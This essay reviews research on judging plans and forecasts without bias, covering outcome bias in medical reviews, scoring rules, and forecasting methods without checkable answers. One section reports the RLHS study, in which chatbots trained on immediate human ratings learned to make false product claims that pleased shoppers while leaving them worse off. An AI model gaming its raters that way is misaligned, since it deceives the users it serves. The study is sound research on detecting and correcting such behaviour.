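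A researcher can still leave out values that matter. Neither weighting includes the evenings at home that nurses would lose, so a reviewer who rejected the plan for that reason would be marked wrong under the first. Reviewers should therefore be able to add their own set of values, as long as they state it before giving their verdict.

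## Judging with the outcome known

A panel can also make an answer key by judging a plan after someone has carried it out. For example, experts could wait a year, see how the clinic's evening opening went, and then say whether the plan was flawed. The World Bank does something similar when it rates a project's design after the project has closed. In experiments with doctors, knowing the outcome distorted judgments of past decisions, but in an experiment with shopping chatbots it corrected ratings that were badly wrong. The effects differed because the judges had to decide different things.

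### The same care, a different injury

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only the injury: a temporary one became a plausible permanent one, or the reverse. Each anaesthetist saw only one version of a case and did not know the purpose of the study. They rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

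In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers rated the care significantly worse when the injury was permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points.

The result is also quoted as "30%", which is easy to misread. The summary on AHRQ PSNet (2011), a US government site on patient safety, says care with a severe outcome was about 30% more likely to be judged substandard. The original figures are in percentage points, so the effect is larger than the summary suggests. If 35% of ratings were "substandard" after a temporary injury, "30% more likely" would mean about 46% after a permanent one, but a rise of 31 points would mean 66%. The original figures also count only "appropriate" ratings, and some of the ratings lost from that category may have become "impossible to judge" rather than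 "substandard".

Knowing the outcome can also make assessors look more reliable than they are. In *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, Cooper reports a talk by Cheney about a related study in which pairs of reviewers read the same malpractice claims. They agreed only slightly about the care when the injury was temporary, but fairly well when it was permanent. They may have agreed more in the permanent cases because they tended to condemn care that ended in permanent harm.

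### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Knowing the outcome can distort a judgment in two ways. Hindsight bias is the tendency to exaggerate how predictable an outcome was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by telling people how a scenario had ended and asking them to estimate what probability people who did not know the ending would have given it. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities such people actually gave. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate decisions more harshly when they turn out badly, and it can occur even when everyone agrees on what the odds were.

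Suppose a reviewer estimated a 10% risk of a morning nurse shortage and approved the clinic's plan, and the shortage then happened. An assessor with hindsight bias says the risk was obviously closer to 40%. An assessor with outcome bias accepts the 10% estimate but calls the approval a poor decision because the shortage happened.

Baron and Hershey isolated outcome bias by telling participants the odds. In one of their five experiments, 20 students rated a doctor's decision to perform a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the decision scored 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Of eight students asked whether outcomes should count, seven said no. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had, on average, rated decisions higher when they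 turned out well.

Even an outcome that never happened could change a rating. In another experiment, a man took a certain $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice at 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if they learned that it would have won.

The bias can also reverse the correct ranking of two decision makers. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, and that each red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In two of the four conditions, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching was a mistake after a win, because a red card suggests that the unknown deck is more than half red, but sensible after a loss. Yet of the 29 students who read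 that the classmate won both draws, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the classmate lost both, three became more willing and 12 less.

Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, measured outcome bias and hindsight bias in 191 Dutch doctors. Each doctor read four emergency cases with a good ending, a bad ending or no ending, then judged whether the care was adequate and estimated the chance of a bad outcome. The cases came from an earlier American study, and the care they described ranged from excellent to poor.

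| Case | Quality of care, set in advance | Rated adequate: good ending / none / bad ending | Estimated chance of a bad outcome: good ending / none / bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Good | 88% / 84% / 44% | 20% / 15% / 32% |
| Trauma | Below average | 43% / 31% / 9% | 32% / 32% / 44% |
| Chest pain | Poor | 24% / 8% / 5% | 38% / 49% / 62% |

In the fourth case, a headache with excellent care, the ending made no significant difference to the verdicts. Among the other cases, a bad ending lowered the verdicts most when care was good, and a good ending raised them most when care was poor. An answer key based on these verdicts would therefore rate good care too low or poor care too high, depending on how the case happened to end.

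### What this does to an answer key

We can roughly estimate the damage from the Dutch figures. Suppose doctors like these label 100 past plans. Fifty are sound and as easy to judge as the abdominal pain case, and 50 are flawed and as easy to judge as the chest pain case. Suppose also that sound plans succeed 80% of the time and flawed ones 50%, as in the first section's example.

| Plans | Number | Wrong labels, outcome hidden | Wrong labels, outcome known |
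|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, succeeded | 40 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Sound, failed | 10 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Flawed, succeeded | 25 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Flawed, failed | 25 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Total | 100 | 12.0 | 17.7 |

Knowing the outcome helps assessors a little when it matches the quality of the plan, but hurts them a lot when it doesn't. If a reviewer rightly approved the ten sound plans that failed, assessors who knew the outcomes would mark the reviewer wrong on more than half of them. Two cases are too few to tell how large the effect would be elsewhere. The result also depends on the assessors already being good at judging plans. Assessors who could not judge plans at all would do better going by the outcome, which matches the quality of these plans 65% of the time, than guessing.

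Knowing the outcome can also bias a key that counts flaws. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which doctors reviewed a colleague's diagnostic reasoning in an ambiguous case. The doctors found twice as many errors when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong, although the reasoning was identical.

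### Malpractice cases where the ending mattered little

Arthur Hartz and colleagues at the University of Iowa found contrary evidence when they sent doctors one-page summaries of malpractice cases and asked whether the patient should have gone to a specialist. They also wrote three variations on two of the cases. Changing the patient's outcome barely affected the doctors' answers, while changing the symptoms affected them substantially.

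*Physician surveys could be used in malpractice cases* (2002) illustrates the finding with two patients. Most of the doctors thought that a patient with unusual symptoms who died of a heart attack had received adequate care, but 80% thought the care was inadequate for a young woman who survived a late diagnosis of appendicitis. This comparison is weak evidence on its own because the cases differ in much more than their outcomes. The variations are better evidence, though there were only three.

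The questions asked may explain part of the difference. Caplan and colleagues asked for a personal judgment of whether care had been reasonable and prudent, which the injury could easily influence. A doctor deciding on a referral can reason forward from the symptoms. The Iowa summaries also quoted expert witnesses from both sides. Baron and Hershey found some evidence that an outcome draws attention to the arguments that fit it, so reading both sides may have reduced the outcome's influence. Nobody has tested either explanation directly. Still, someone building a key for plans could reasonably ask assessors "What would you have changed?" instead of "Was it reasonable to approve this?"

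### When seeing the outcome corrects a rating

Developers often train AI models on people's ratings of the models' answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. People usually rate an answer before acting on it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when raters see the consequences first.

Their main experiment used chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper might need a television with 8K resolution and want the cheapest one that has it. The chatbot can see the prices and features of three televisions, but the shopper has to ask for them. To produce enough training data, the researchers had a larger AI model play the shopper and compare the service at two shops. In the standard version, the model chose between the shops right after the conversations. In the hindsight version, it first learned whether the item it had bought met its requirement.

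The researchers also calculated each shopper's true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that lacks the required feature scores −1. Any other purchase scores the lowest price at which the shopper could have met the requirement, divided by the price paid. If the cheapest 8K television costs $1,438, a shopper who pays $1,860 for another one scores 0.77.

When chatbots were trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while true utility fell. One chatbot ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and a true utility of −0.71. It had learned to please shoppers with false claims. In one conversation, a chatbot trained this way recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K, although its table did not specify that set's resolution. When the judge saw outcomes before rating, the same model reached a true utility of 0.18. Its satisfaction was lower,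 at 0.41, but closer to its true utility.

The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, each of whom used one chatbot in one shopping scenario. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the item, which provided a measure of regret.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with outcomes shown first |
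|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings given before the outcome was known hardly differ, so no one could have used them to tell which chatbot was misleading its customers. People who approve AI-written plans because the plans read well face a similar risk.

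### Why the adviser can't talk up the outcome

Liang and colleagues explain the improvement by separating two values. The *foresight value* of a piece of advice is how well the person expects things to go after hearing it. The *hindsight value* is how well things go for that person according to a separate model of the world. In the paper's notation, leaving out the time subscripts:

foresight value: V→(zᴴ; θᴴ) = E[EU(s, zᴴ; θᴴ)], with s drawn from bᴴ(· | zᴴ)

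hindsight value: V←(zᴴ; θᴴ) = E[EU(s, zᴴ; θᴴ)], with s drawn from Pᵂ(· | zᵂ)

Here s is the state of the world, such as which televisions really have 8K, zᴴ is the person's state of mind after the conversation, and θᴴ is the person's preferences. EU is the expected utility of what the person goes on to do, and E is an average over the possible states s. The formulas differ only in where s comes from. In the foresight formula it comes from bᴴ, the person's own beliefs, which depend on the conversation, while in the hindsight formula it comes from Pᵂ, the world model's probabilities, which depend on the model's own information zᵂ.

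The chatbot's words can change zᴴ, so under foresight a false claim about 8K raises the value directly, because the shopper now believes the television is better. Under hindsight, the researchers keep the conversation out of the world model's input, so the false claim can't change how the simulated television performs. The chatbot can still influence which television the shopper buys, but it benefits only if the model predicts that the purchase will turn out well.

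Liang and colleagues add that this holds even if the world model is inaccurate, since the chatbot has no incentive to distort it. They are right about the incentive, but a chatbot can exploit an error it didn't cause. For example, if a world model wrongly predicts that retired patients will happily switch to evening appointments, an AI planner trained against it would be rewarded for proposing evening hours everywhere.

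### Televisions have a specification sheet

In the shopping experiment, the researchers generated every product from a list of eight features and a price, so the correct answer to "Does it have 8K?" was already recorded. When they replaced the large world model with the chatbot's own smaller model, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, but the smaller model was still predicting recorded facts. No one yet knows how many of the clinic's nurses will resign or how many patients will stop coming. A simulated outcome for the clinic is therefore another forecast, and if the same AI system writes the plan and simulates the result, it may overlook the same problem in both.

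The outcomes shown were also incomplete. In one case a shopper needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot mentioned only a $950 model, although another with adjustable racks cost $770. The shopper bought the expensive one, and the simulated outcome showed that its racks were adjustable but not that a cheaper model had them too. Ratings and utility moved closer together when the researchers showed the judge full information about every option. Doing the same for a real plan would require knowing the results of all the alternatives.

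Slow consequences are a problem even for a perfect simulation if it stops too early. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a judge can miss by seeing only N steps ahead. In their model, each later step counts for less than the one before by a factor γ, and the share of the total possible value that lies beyond the simulation is at most

unseen share = γ^(N + 1)

A simulation of 12 further months leaves up to 25% unseen if each month counts 90% as much as the one before, and up to 88% if each counts 99% as much. The proof therefore offers little reassurance about plans whose main effects come after many years.

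### What the judge is trying to find out

Knowing the outcome helps people judge how things went, but it biases their judgment of whether anyone could have seen the flaw beforehand. People in the shopping study were judging how their purchase had gone, so they needed to know whether the television had 8K. The anaesthetists had to judge whether a colleague had acted reasonably with the information available at the time, which did not include the patient's later injury.

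Baron and Hershey also point out that outcomes are legitimate evidence when the decision maker had information that the judge lacks. Only the chatbot had the table, so a television without 8K was good evidence that it had misled the shopper. In the bypass case, the students had all the information that the doctor had, so they could learn nothing more about the decision from the patient's death.

An AI system that writes a plan may have information that it left out, so the plan's failure is some evidence against the system. The failure is much weaker evidence against a reviewer who saw only the plan, at least when the assessor can read exactly what the reviewer read.

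An inquiry into the clinic would have to answer three questions. The first is whether waiting times rose, which requires knowing the outcome. The second is whether a shortage of morning nurses was the cause, which requires knowing the outcome and having some idea of what would have happened without the shortage. The third is whether the reviewer should have noticed the risk, and assessors who don't know the answers to the first two should decide it.

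### Recording judgments before the outcome

Warning assessors about these biases is unlikely to be enough, since Baron and Hershey's students showed outcome bias even when they believed that outcomes should not count. Asking for reasons may not help much either. Van Sassen and colleagues gave 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors six cases in which the trainee had overlooked a second possible diagnosis. In one, the trainee treated breathlessness as pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. Supervisors gave the trainee an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered anyway, and 5.25 when the patient got worse. The pass mark was 6, so the worse outcome changed the average from a pass to a fail.

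The supervisors also wrote feedback and then scored the trainee again, but the scores did not change significantly. About 97% of their comments were about the trainee's reasoning, not the result. Someone who read only the comments would have had little reason to suspect that the result had influenced the score.

A sealed judgment is a stronger safeguard. The reviewer records a verdict, a probability of failure and any objections before the plan begins, and nobody can change the record later. This keeps reviewers from misremembering their judgment as better than it was, and critics from claiming an approval the reviewer never gave.

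Someone still has to interpret the sealed record, and a comment such as "Staffing may be tight" looks like foresight if the mornings run short of nurses and like routine caution if they don't. The reviewer can reduce this problem by naming a specific failure and how to recognise it, as with the research ideas. But a record of what the reviewer thought can't establish what a careful reviewer should have thought. If the reviewer put the risk of a shortage at 10% and the shortage happened, that one event doesn't show whether 10% was a reasonable estimate.

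### Hiding the outcome from assessors

Assessors who don't know the outcome can help judge a past decision. Graber, Hartz and colleagues (2005), in *An Alternative Method of Determining Standard of Care in Alleged Cases of Malpractice*, tried this on a real lawsuit over a woman who had died in hospital. They sent 36 doctors a summary of her case that stopped a few hours before her death, and 34 replied. The researchers asked for possible diagnoses straight after the details of her admission. Nineteen of the 34 listed the correct one, a perforated ulcer, and all of them would have ordered a scan or consulted a surgeon. The doctor being sued had done neither on admission.

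This comes close to measuring whether a flaw was visible. The same method would work for the clinic if 20 new reviewers, who had not heard what happened, read the original plan. If 14 of them warned about the morning shift, the first reviewer missed a flaw that most others would have caught. The estimate would be rough, since 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%. If only one of them raised it, it would be harder to justify blaming the first reviewer.

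Reviewers who aren't told the outcome may still be able to guess it. Graber and colleagues told the doctors that the case was real and that the study aimed to improve the malpractice system, so the doctors could guess that something had gone wrong. The doctors also read about the woman's decline before they rated her care. The 89% of community doctors who called the care substandard were therefore less blind to the outcome than the 19 who named the ulcer. Mixing in cases that ended well would make guessing harder. For a well-known public project, though, it may be impossible to find anyone who hasn't heard the result.

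Hindsight can also affect what goes into the summary. The two doctors who prepared the woman's record selected the decisions most likely to have affected her outcome. A summary of the clinic's plan that focused on the nurses' timetable would draw assessors' attention to the flaw. Assessors should therefore receive everything the original reviewer received, including the irrelevant parts.

A low detection rate can also have different causes. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the shortage, or perhaps one call to the head nurse would have revealed it and none of the 20 blind reviewers made the call. In the second case the risk was knowable, and the plan was flawed even though every reviewer missed it.

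### Giving the same plan opposite endings

Researchers can also measure the bias instead of trying to remove it. They give one group of assessors the plan with a good outcome and another group the same plan with a bad outcome, as in the anaesthesia experiment. If the groups were assigned at random, any difference between their verdicts beyond chance comes from the outcome. Adding a third group that sees no outcome, as in the Dutch study, shows whether a good outcome makes assessors judge the plan more favourably, a bad one makes them judge it more harshly, or both.

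Each assessor should see only one version of each case. Baron and Hershey showed the same students both versions in their early experiments, and many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it. In the heart, liver and testing cases of the first experiment, 46% of the pairs got identical ratings, which may have hidden part of the outcome's effect.

Using separate groups takes many assessors. For a single plan, a study would need about 40 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30-point difference, and nearly 400 to detect a 10-point one. Pooling many plans reduces the number needed for each, but measures only the average bias across them. Long plans are also harder to rewrite than short medical cases, because a convincing opposite ending for a three-year clinic project has to agree with staffing records, budgets and everything else the assessor sees.

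Researchers can measure the average bias from knowing the outcome, but they can't correct each verdict by subtracting it. Suppose 35% of assessors call a plan flawed when told it succeeded, and 65% call the same plan flawed when told it failed. About 30 of every 65 "flawed" verdicts on failed plans are then due to knowing the outcome, but the experiment doesn't show which 30. An institution that used these verdicts to discipline individual reviewers would still punish some of them for bad luck. It could use the result to decide whether to hide outcomes from its assessors, or to put a margin of error on the average score of a large group of reviewers.

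## Forecasts about pandemic policies that could not be checked

If a reviewer records the probability that a plan will succeed, researchers can score that number once someone has carried the plan out. To encourage honesty, they can use a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. The quadratic rule subtracts the Brier score from 1, so that higher is better:

score = 1 − (forecast − outcome)²

Suppose a reviewer believes that the clinic's evening opening has a 70% chance of shortening waits. The expected scores for an honest report and an exaggerated one are:

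report 0.7: 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79

report 0.9: 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.75

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes this rule as strictly proper, which means that reporting anything other than one's true belief lowers one's expected score. But the score can't be calculated without an outcome, and there is no outcome if the clinic never tries opening in the evening.

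### Asking about a policy that may never happen

Governments had the same difficulty in 2020, when they had to choose between pandemic policies without knowing what each would do. One apparent solution is to ask forecasters how many people will die of COVID-19 if the government makes masks compulsory, and how many if it doesn't. The organiser then scores the forecast for the policy the government chose and discards the other.

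Karger, Monrad and colleagues point out in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) that the difference between a forecaster's honest predictions with and without a policy may not be the policy's effect. A government is more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives could still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one. They therefore ask what would happen if the policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same. A government needs that answer, but nobody can observe it for a policy the government doesn't adopt.

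When outcomes can't be checked, Karger and colleagues score forecasts against other people's forecasts. In reciprocal scoring, the organiser divides forecasters with good track records into separate groups and rewards each person for predicting another group's median forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the method using the idea of a "Schelling point", an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it. If forecasters expect one another to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose.

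Forecasters could also converge on a careless answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize if they give the same estimate of pandemic deaths over the next century. They win if all three say 500 million after serious modelling, but also if all say 100 million after a quick search, or zero after no work. Including one person whom the others know to be conscientious rules out the careless answers, provided everyone believes that careful work leads to the same number.

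### A test on questions with known answers

To test whether reciprocal scoring makes forecasts less accurate, the researchers first asked questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the oil price, new COVID-19 cases in India and the temperature in Sydney. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, each with five $100 prizes. Lower error scores are better, and the scores below are scaled so that the control group has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

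| Group | People | How to win a prize | Median error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring | 423 | Be closest to the actual results | −0.53 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | Be closest to a panel of "superforecasters" | −0.52 |
| Control | 433 | By lottery | −0.34 |

Seventeen superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, answered the same questions and had a median error score of −0.87. The groups given ordinary and reciprocal scoring did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.40), and both were significantly more accurate than the control group.

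The ordinary scoring group did better on a secondary measure (−0.61 against −0.51, p = 0.03). Participants gave five values for each quantity, the lowest being one they thought it had a 5% chance of falling below and the highest one they thought it had a 95% chance of falling below. The researchers added up the squared distances between all five values and the actual result. That calculation favours narrow ranges, even when a wide one would better reflect the participant's uncertainty. The ordinary group's typical range was narrower on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two, so its better score may not mean that it knew more.

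Neither group had a perfect incentive to be honest, because only the top five won prizes. Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters competing for a prize that goes to the better score. The first believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which the first forecaster thinks has a 20% chance. If the first reports 95% instead, that forecaster wins if the event happens, and so expects an 80% chance of winning.

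The experiment also didn't test groups of equals predicting one another's answers. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that participants may have trusted the superforecasters' answers more than their own, which would make trying to be accurate an obvious strategy. The instructions also told them this was the best way to win. The result shows that people can forecast well when they expect to be compared with experts, but not that the method works when nobody in either group is known to be a better forecaster.

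### Thirteen policies and two teams

In the second study, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters worked separately for two weeks in the summer of 2020. They first estimated how many people in the United States would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. They then re-estimated deaths for 2020, assuming the government immediately introduced one of 11 policies or one of two bundles of policies. The difference between the two 2020 estimates was the number of lives they expected the policy to save. Each person's bonus depended on the average squared distance between their forecasts and the other team's medians.

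The forecasters expected a combination of compulsory masks, free masks by post and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths in 2020, with a median estimate of 48,000. Their median estimates were 27,500 for the stay-at-home order alone, 20,750 for compulsory masks alone and zero for a $20 billion vaccine prize.

The two teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020. Karger and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 for 2021, with a p-value below 0.001. That p-value needs checking, because forecasters estimated the effects of only five policies for that year, too few to produce a value so low.

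Some of the agreement for 2020 required no knowledge of epidemics, because a bundle of policies should save at least as many lives as each policy in it, and banning gatherings of more than 10 people should save at least as many as banning gatherings of more than 50. The teams could also read the same published models and news reports, so they could make the same mistakes without communicating.

The estimates of total deaths can be checked, and they were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The typical forecaster had given only a 5% chance that the full-year total would exceed 300,000. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who matched the other team's median would have received full marks however far that median was from the truth.

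These errors don't show that the ranking of policies was wrong, because someone can underestimate an epidemic and still know which measures work best. But the teams could also have agreed on a wrong ranking. Later studies of similar policies supported the low ranking for bans on large gatherings, but several found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues suggest that the stay-at-home order in their tournament was stricter than many real ones. That is plausible, but if so, the later studies can't settle whether the forecasters were right.

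### How a correct objection loses marks

Suppose two panels estimate the chance that the clinic's plan will shorten waits. The second panel's forecasts are 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80%, so its median is 70%. One reviewer on the first panel realises that older patients prefer the mornings and correctly puts the chance at 30%. A colleague on the same panel misses this and says 70%. The table gives their scores under the quadratic rule, first with the second panel's median in place of the outcome and then with the outcome itself.

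| Reviewer | Forecast | Score against the other panel | Expected score against the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the problem | 70% | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Noticed the problem | 30% | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The colleague gets full marks for sharing the other panel's blind spot, while the reviewer with the correct objection loses marks. A fixed panel of experts can misjudge reviewers in the same way, but reviewers who know that their reward depends on agreement also have a reason to keep quiet. Say the reviewer who noticed the problem thinks there is a 20% chance that the other panel noticed it too and has a median of 30%, and an 80% chance that its median is 70%. The report with the best expected score is the average of the two:

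0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 70% = 62%

The clinic would then receive a forecast of 62% from the only person who knows that the plan will probably fail.

Of the 19 COVID-19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey, seven said they had sometimes given answers that differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average. Seven said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Three thought they might have information that the other team lacked.

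Karger and colleagues recommend large teams to reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If each has only a 1% chance, that rises to about 61%. Anyone who finds the fact must also persuade enough teammates to move the median. Large teams should therefore help when the fact is in an obscure published study, but not when only the clinic's receptionist knows it.

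Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, illustrate the same problem with the question of which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, so an expert who is paid for agreeing with others may say Florida despite knowing the answer is Maine. They also warn that people marking essays can easily agree by checking only the grammar and missing serious errors in the argument. Reviewers of plans could similarly agree about whether a plan reads well.

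The proposed remedy assumes that experts can predict what less informed people will say. The clinic reviewer could report both "most people will approve this" and "I expect it to fail", and the payment formula would give more weight to the better-informed answer. But the payments still depend on comparing reports, so it remains hard to reward a reviewer for reporting a fact that no other reviewer knows.

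### Other ways to score reports against reports

Reciprocal scoring belongs to a family of methods for questions without a checkable answer. Lehmann reviews more than 25 of them, including these five.

| Method | What earns a good score | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | Giving the same answer as someone else | The true answer is the easiest one to agree on |
| Proxy scoring | Being close to a combination of other people's answers | Each person thinks the combination is more accurate than their own answer |
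| Reciprocal scoring | Being close to another group's median | The other group is capable and trying to be accurate |
| Peer prediction | Giving a verdict that helps to predict another person's verdict | The organiser knows people's initial beliefs and how evidence changes them |
| Bayesian truth serum | Giving an answer that is more common than people predicted | Many people take part, with the same initial beliefs |

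Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, can reward an honest objection even when the next reviewer will probably approve. Suppose everyone knows that 20% of plans are flawed, and that reviewers notice a problem in 70% of flawed plans and 20% of sound ones. A second reviewer then has a 43% chance of flagging a plan that the first flagged, and a 24% chance of flagging one that the first approved. The organiser converts the first reviewer's verdict into the matching forecast, 43% or 24%, and scores that forecast against the second reviewer's verdict.

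If the second reviewer is honest, a reviewer who has noticed a problem expects to score 0.75 for flagging the plan and 0.72 for approving it. Honest reviewers average 0.80 over all plans. Although the method is meant to reward careful review, reviewers would each score 0.94 if they all agreed to approve every plan without reviewing it, because the forecast of 24% is always fairly close to the actual share of flags, which would be zero.

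Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which players of a simple peer-prediction game soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more. People paid a flat fee were more truthful. Coordination was unusually easy because players repeated the game many times and could see what each combination of reports would pay.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. If reviewers predict that 10% will flag a plan and 25% do, flagging it earns extra credit because it was more common than predicted. This helps an informed minority, but a single flag among 20 reviewers is only 5% and would lose credit unless the others had expected even fewer.

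Most tests of the truth serum told participants that honesty would earn them the most money, without explaining the formula. Participants who got that message reported more accurately, but Lehmann points out that the message alone, rather than the formula, could explain the improvement. He concludes that the evidence for these methods is too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet.

### Lying about the option nobody will choose

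A reviewer's forecast often determines which plan goes ahead, which gives the reviewer a separate reason to lie. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind power, whichever has the better forecast. The current forecast gives solar a two-in-three chance of making a profit and wind a two-in-five chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one in three. The company pays the expert for improving the forecast of whichever option it chooses.

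If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind and the expert gets no points, because the expert didn't change that forecast. If the expert claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and gives the expert an expected 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast. Nobody discovers the lie, because the company never invests in wind. The company then has a one-in-three chance of profit instead of two in five.

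The same thing can happen with a single adviser. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example whose numbers can be applied to the clinic. Suppose evening opening has a 50% chance of success and Saturday opening has a 25% chance, and the clinic picks the option with the higher forecast. An honest adviser expects to score 0.75 on evening opening. If the adviser says that evening opening has only a 20% chance, the clinic opens on Saturdays instead and the adviser expects to score 0.81. The adviser gains by steering the clinic to the worse plan because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance.

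### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues prove that, in a market where several experts make forecasts, the decision maker can guarantee incentives for honest forecasts only by giving every option some chance of being chosen. The decision maker must also correct for some options being chosen less often than others, which they can do by dividing each score by the probability of choosing that option. If the clinic chooses the option with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time, it would divide the score by 0.9 when it chooses the first and by 0.1 when it chooses the second.

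| How the clinic chooses and scores | Honest adviser | Adviser who says 20% for evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better forecast | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Picks it 90% of the time, ordinary scores | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Picks it 90% of the time, divided scores | 1.56 | 1.47 |

Random choice alone isn't enough, because the clinic still checks the lie too rarely. With divided scores, when the clinic chooses the less likely option, the forecast for it counts ten times as much. Both forecasts then count equally on average, and the lie worsens the adviser's average score by 0.09. Approving some plans at random can therefore give reviewers a reason to be honest and help measure how good they are.

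Under this method, the clinic chooses the worse plan one time in ten, which lowers the overall chance of success from 50% to 47.5%. It can make that reduction as small as it likes by choosing the worse plan less often, but the payments then become extreme. If the clinic pays $100 per point and chooses the worse plan one time in 1,000, it might occasionally owe the adviser $100,000 for one forecast. Like the lottery among rejected plans, this method is unsuitable for plans that could cause a disaster.

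*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes another approach, which avoids random choice by asking for forecasts of a proxy that people can observe whichever plan they choose. For example, reviewers could predict how many patients will say in a survey that they would come in the evening. The clinic can run the survey even if it never changes its hours, although patients may not do what they say.

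The decision maker can also ask a single expert for a recommendation instead of forecasts. If the clinic pays the adviser $100 when the chosen plan succeeds, the adviser can expect to earn $50 on average by recommending evening opening and $25 by recommending Saturdays. The adviser then wants the same result as the clinic, but the clinic learns little about how well the adviser understands either plan.

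### What the 2025 theorem rules out

In October 2025, Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules, which use only the forecast for the chosen option and what happened, can fail even for that option. When the forecast influences the choice, these rules cannot guarantee that a correct forecast always earns the best expected score. The proof applies to rules that sometimes give a slightly wrong forecast of a predictable event a better expected score than a perfect forecast of an unpredictable one, as the quadratic rule does.

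For example, suppose evening opening has a 50% chance of success and Saturday opening has a 10% chance. Saturday opening is cheaper, so the clinic will choose it if the adviser forecasts at least a 20% chance of success. If the adviser honestly reports 10%, the clinic opens in the evenings and the adviser expects to score 0.75. If the adviser reports 20%, the clinic opens on Saturdays and the adviser expects to score 0.90, so the best-scoring forecast overstates the chosen plan's chance of success.

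The theorem holds even if the forecast affects the result only through the choice of plan. It also holds when every option has some chance of being chosen, which is why random choice needs the correction for probability. The theorem doesn't rule out that correction, because the corrected score uses the probabilities as well as the forecast and the outcome. It also doesn't rule out rewarding an adviser for how well the chosen plan turns out when the decision maker always follows the better forecast, or having forecasters compete for a fixed total reward. Boeken and colleagues also show that an organiser with repeated results for each option can estimate how unpredictable those results are and remove that part from the score. A plan carried out only once doesn't provide enough data for this.

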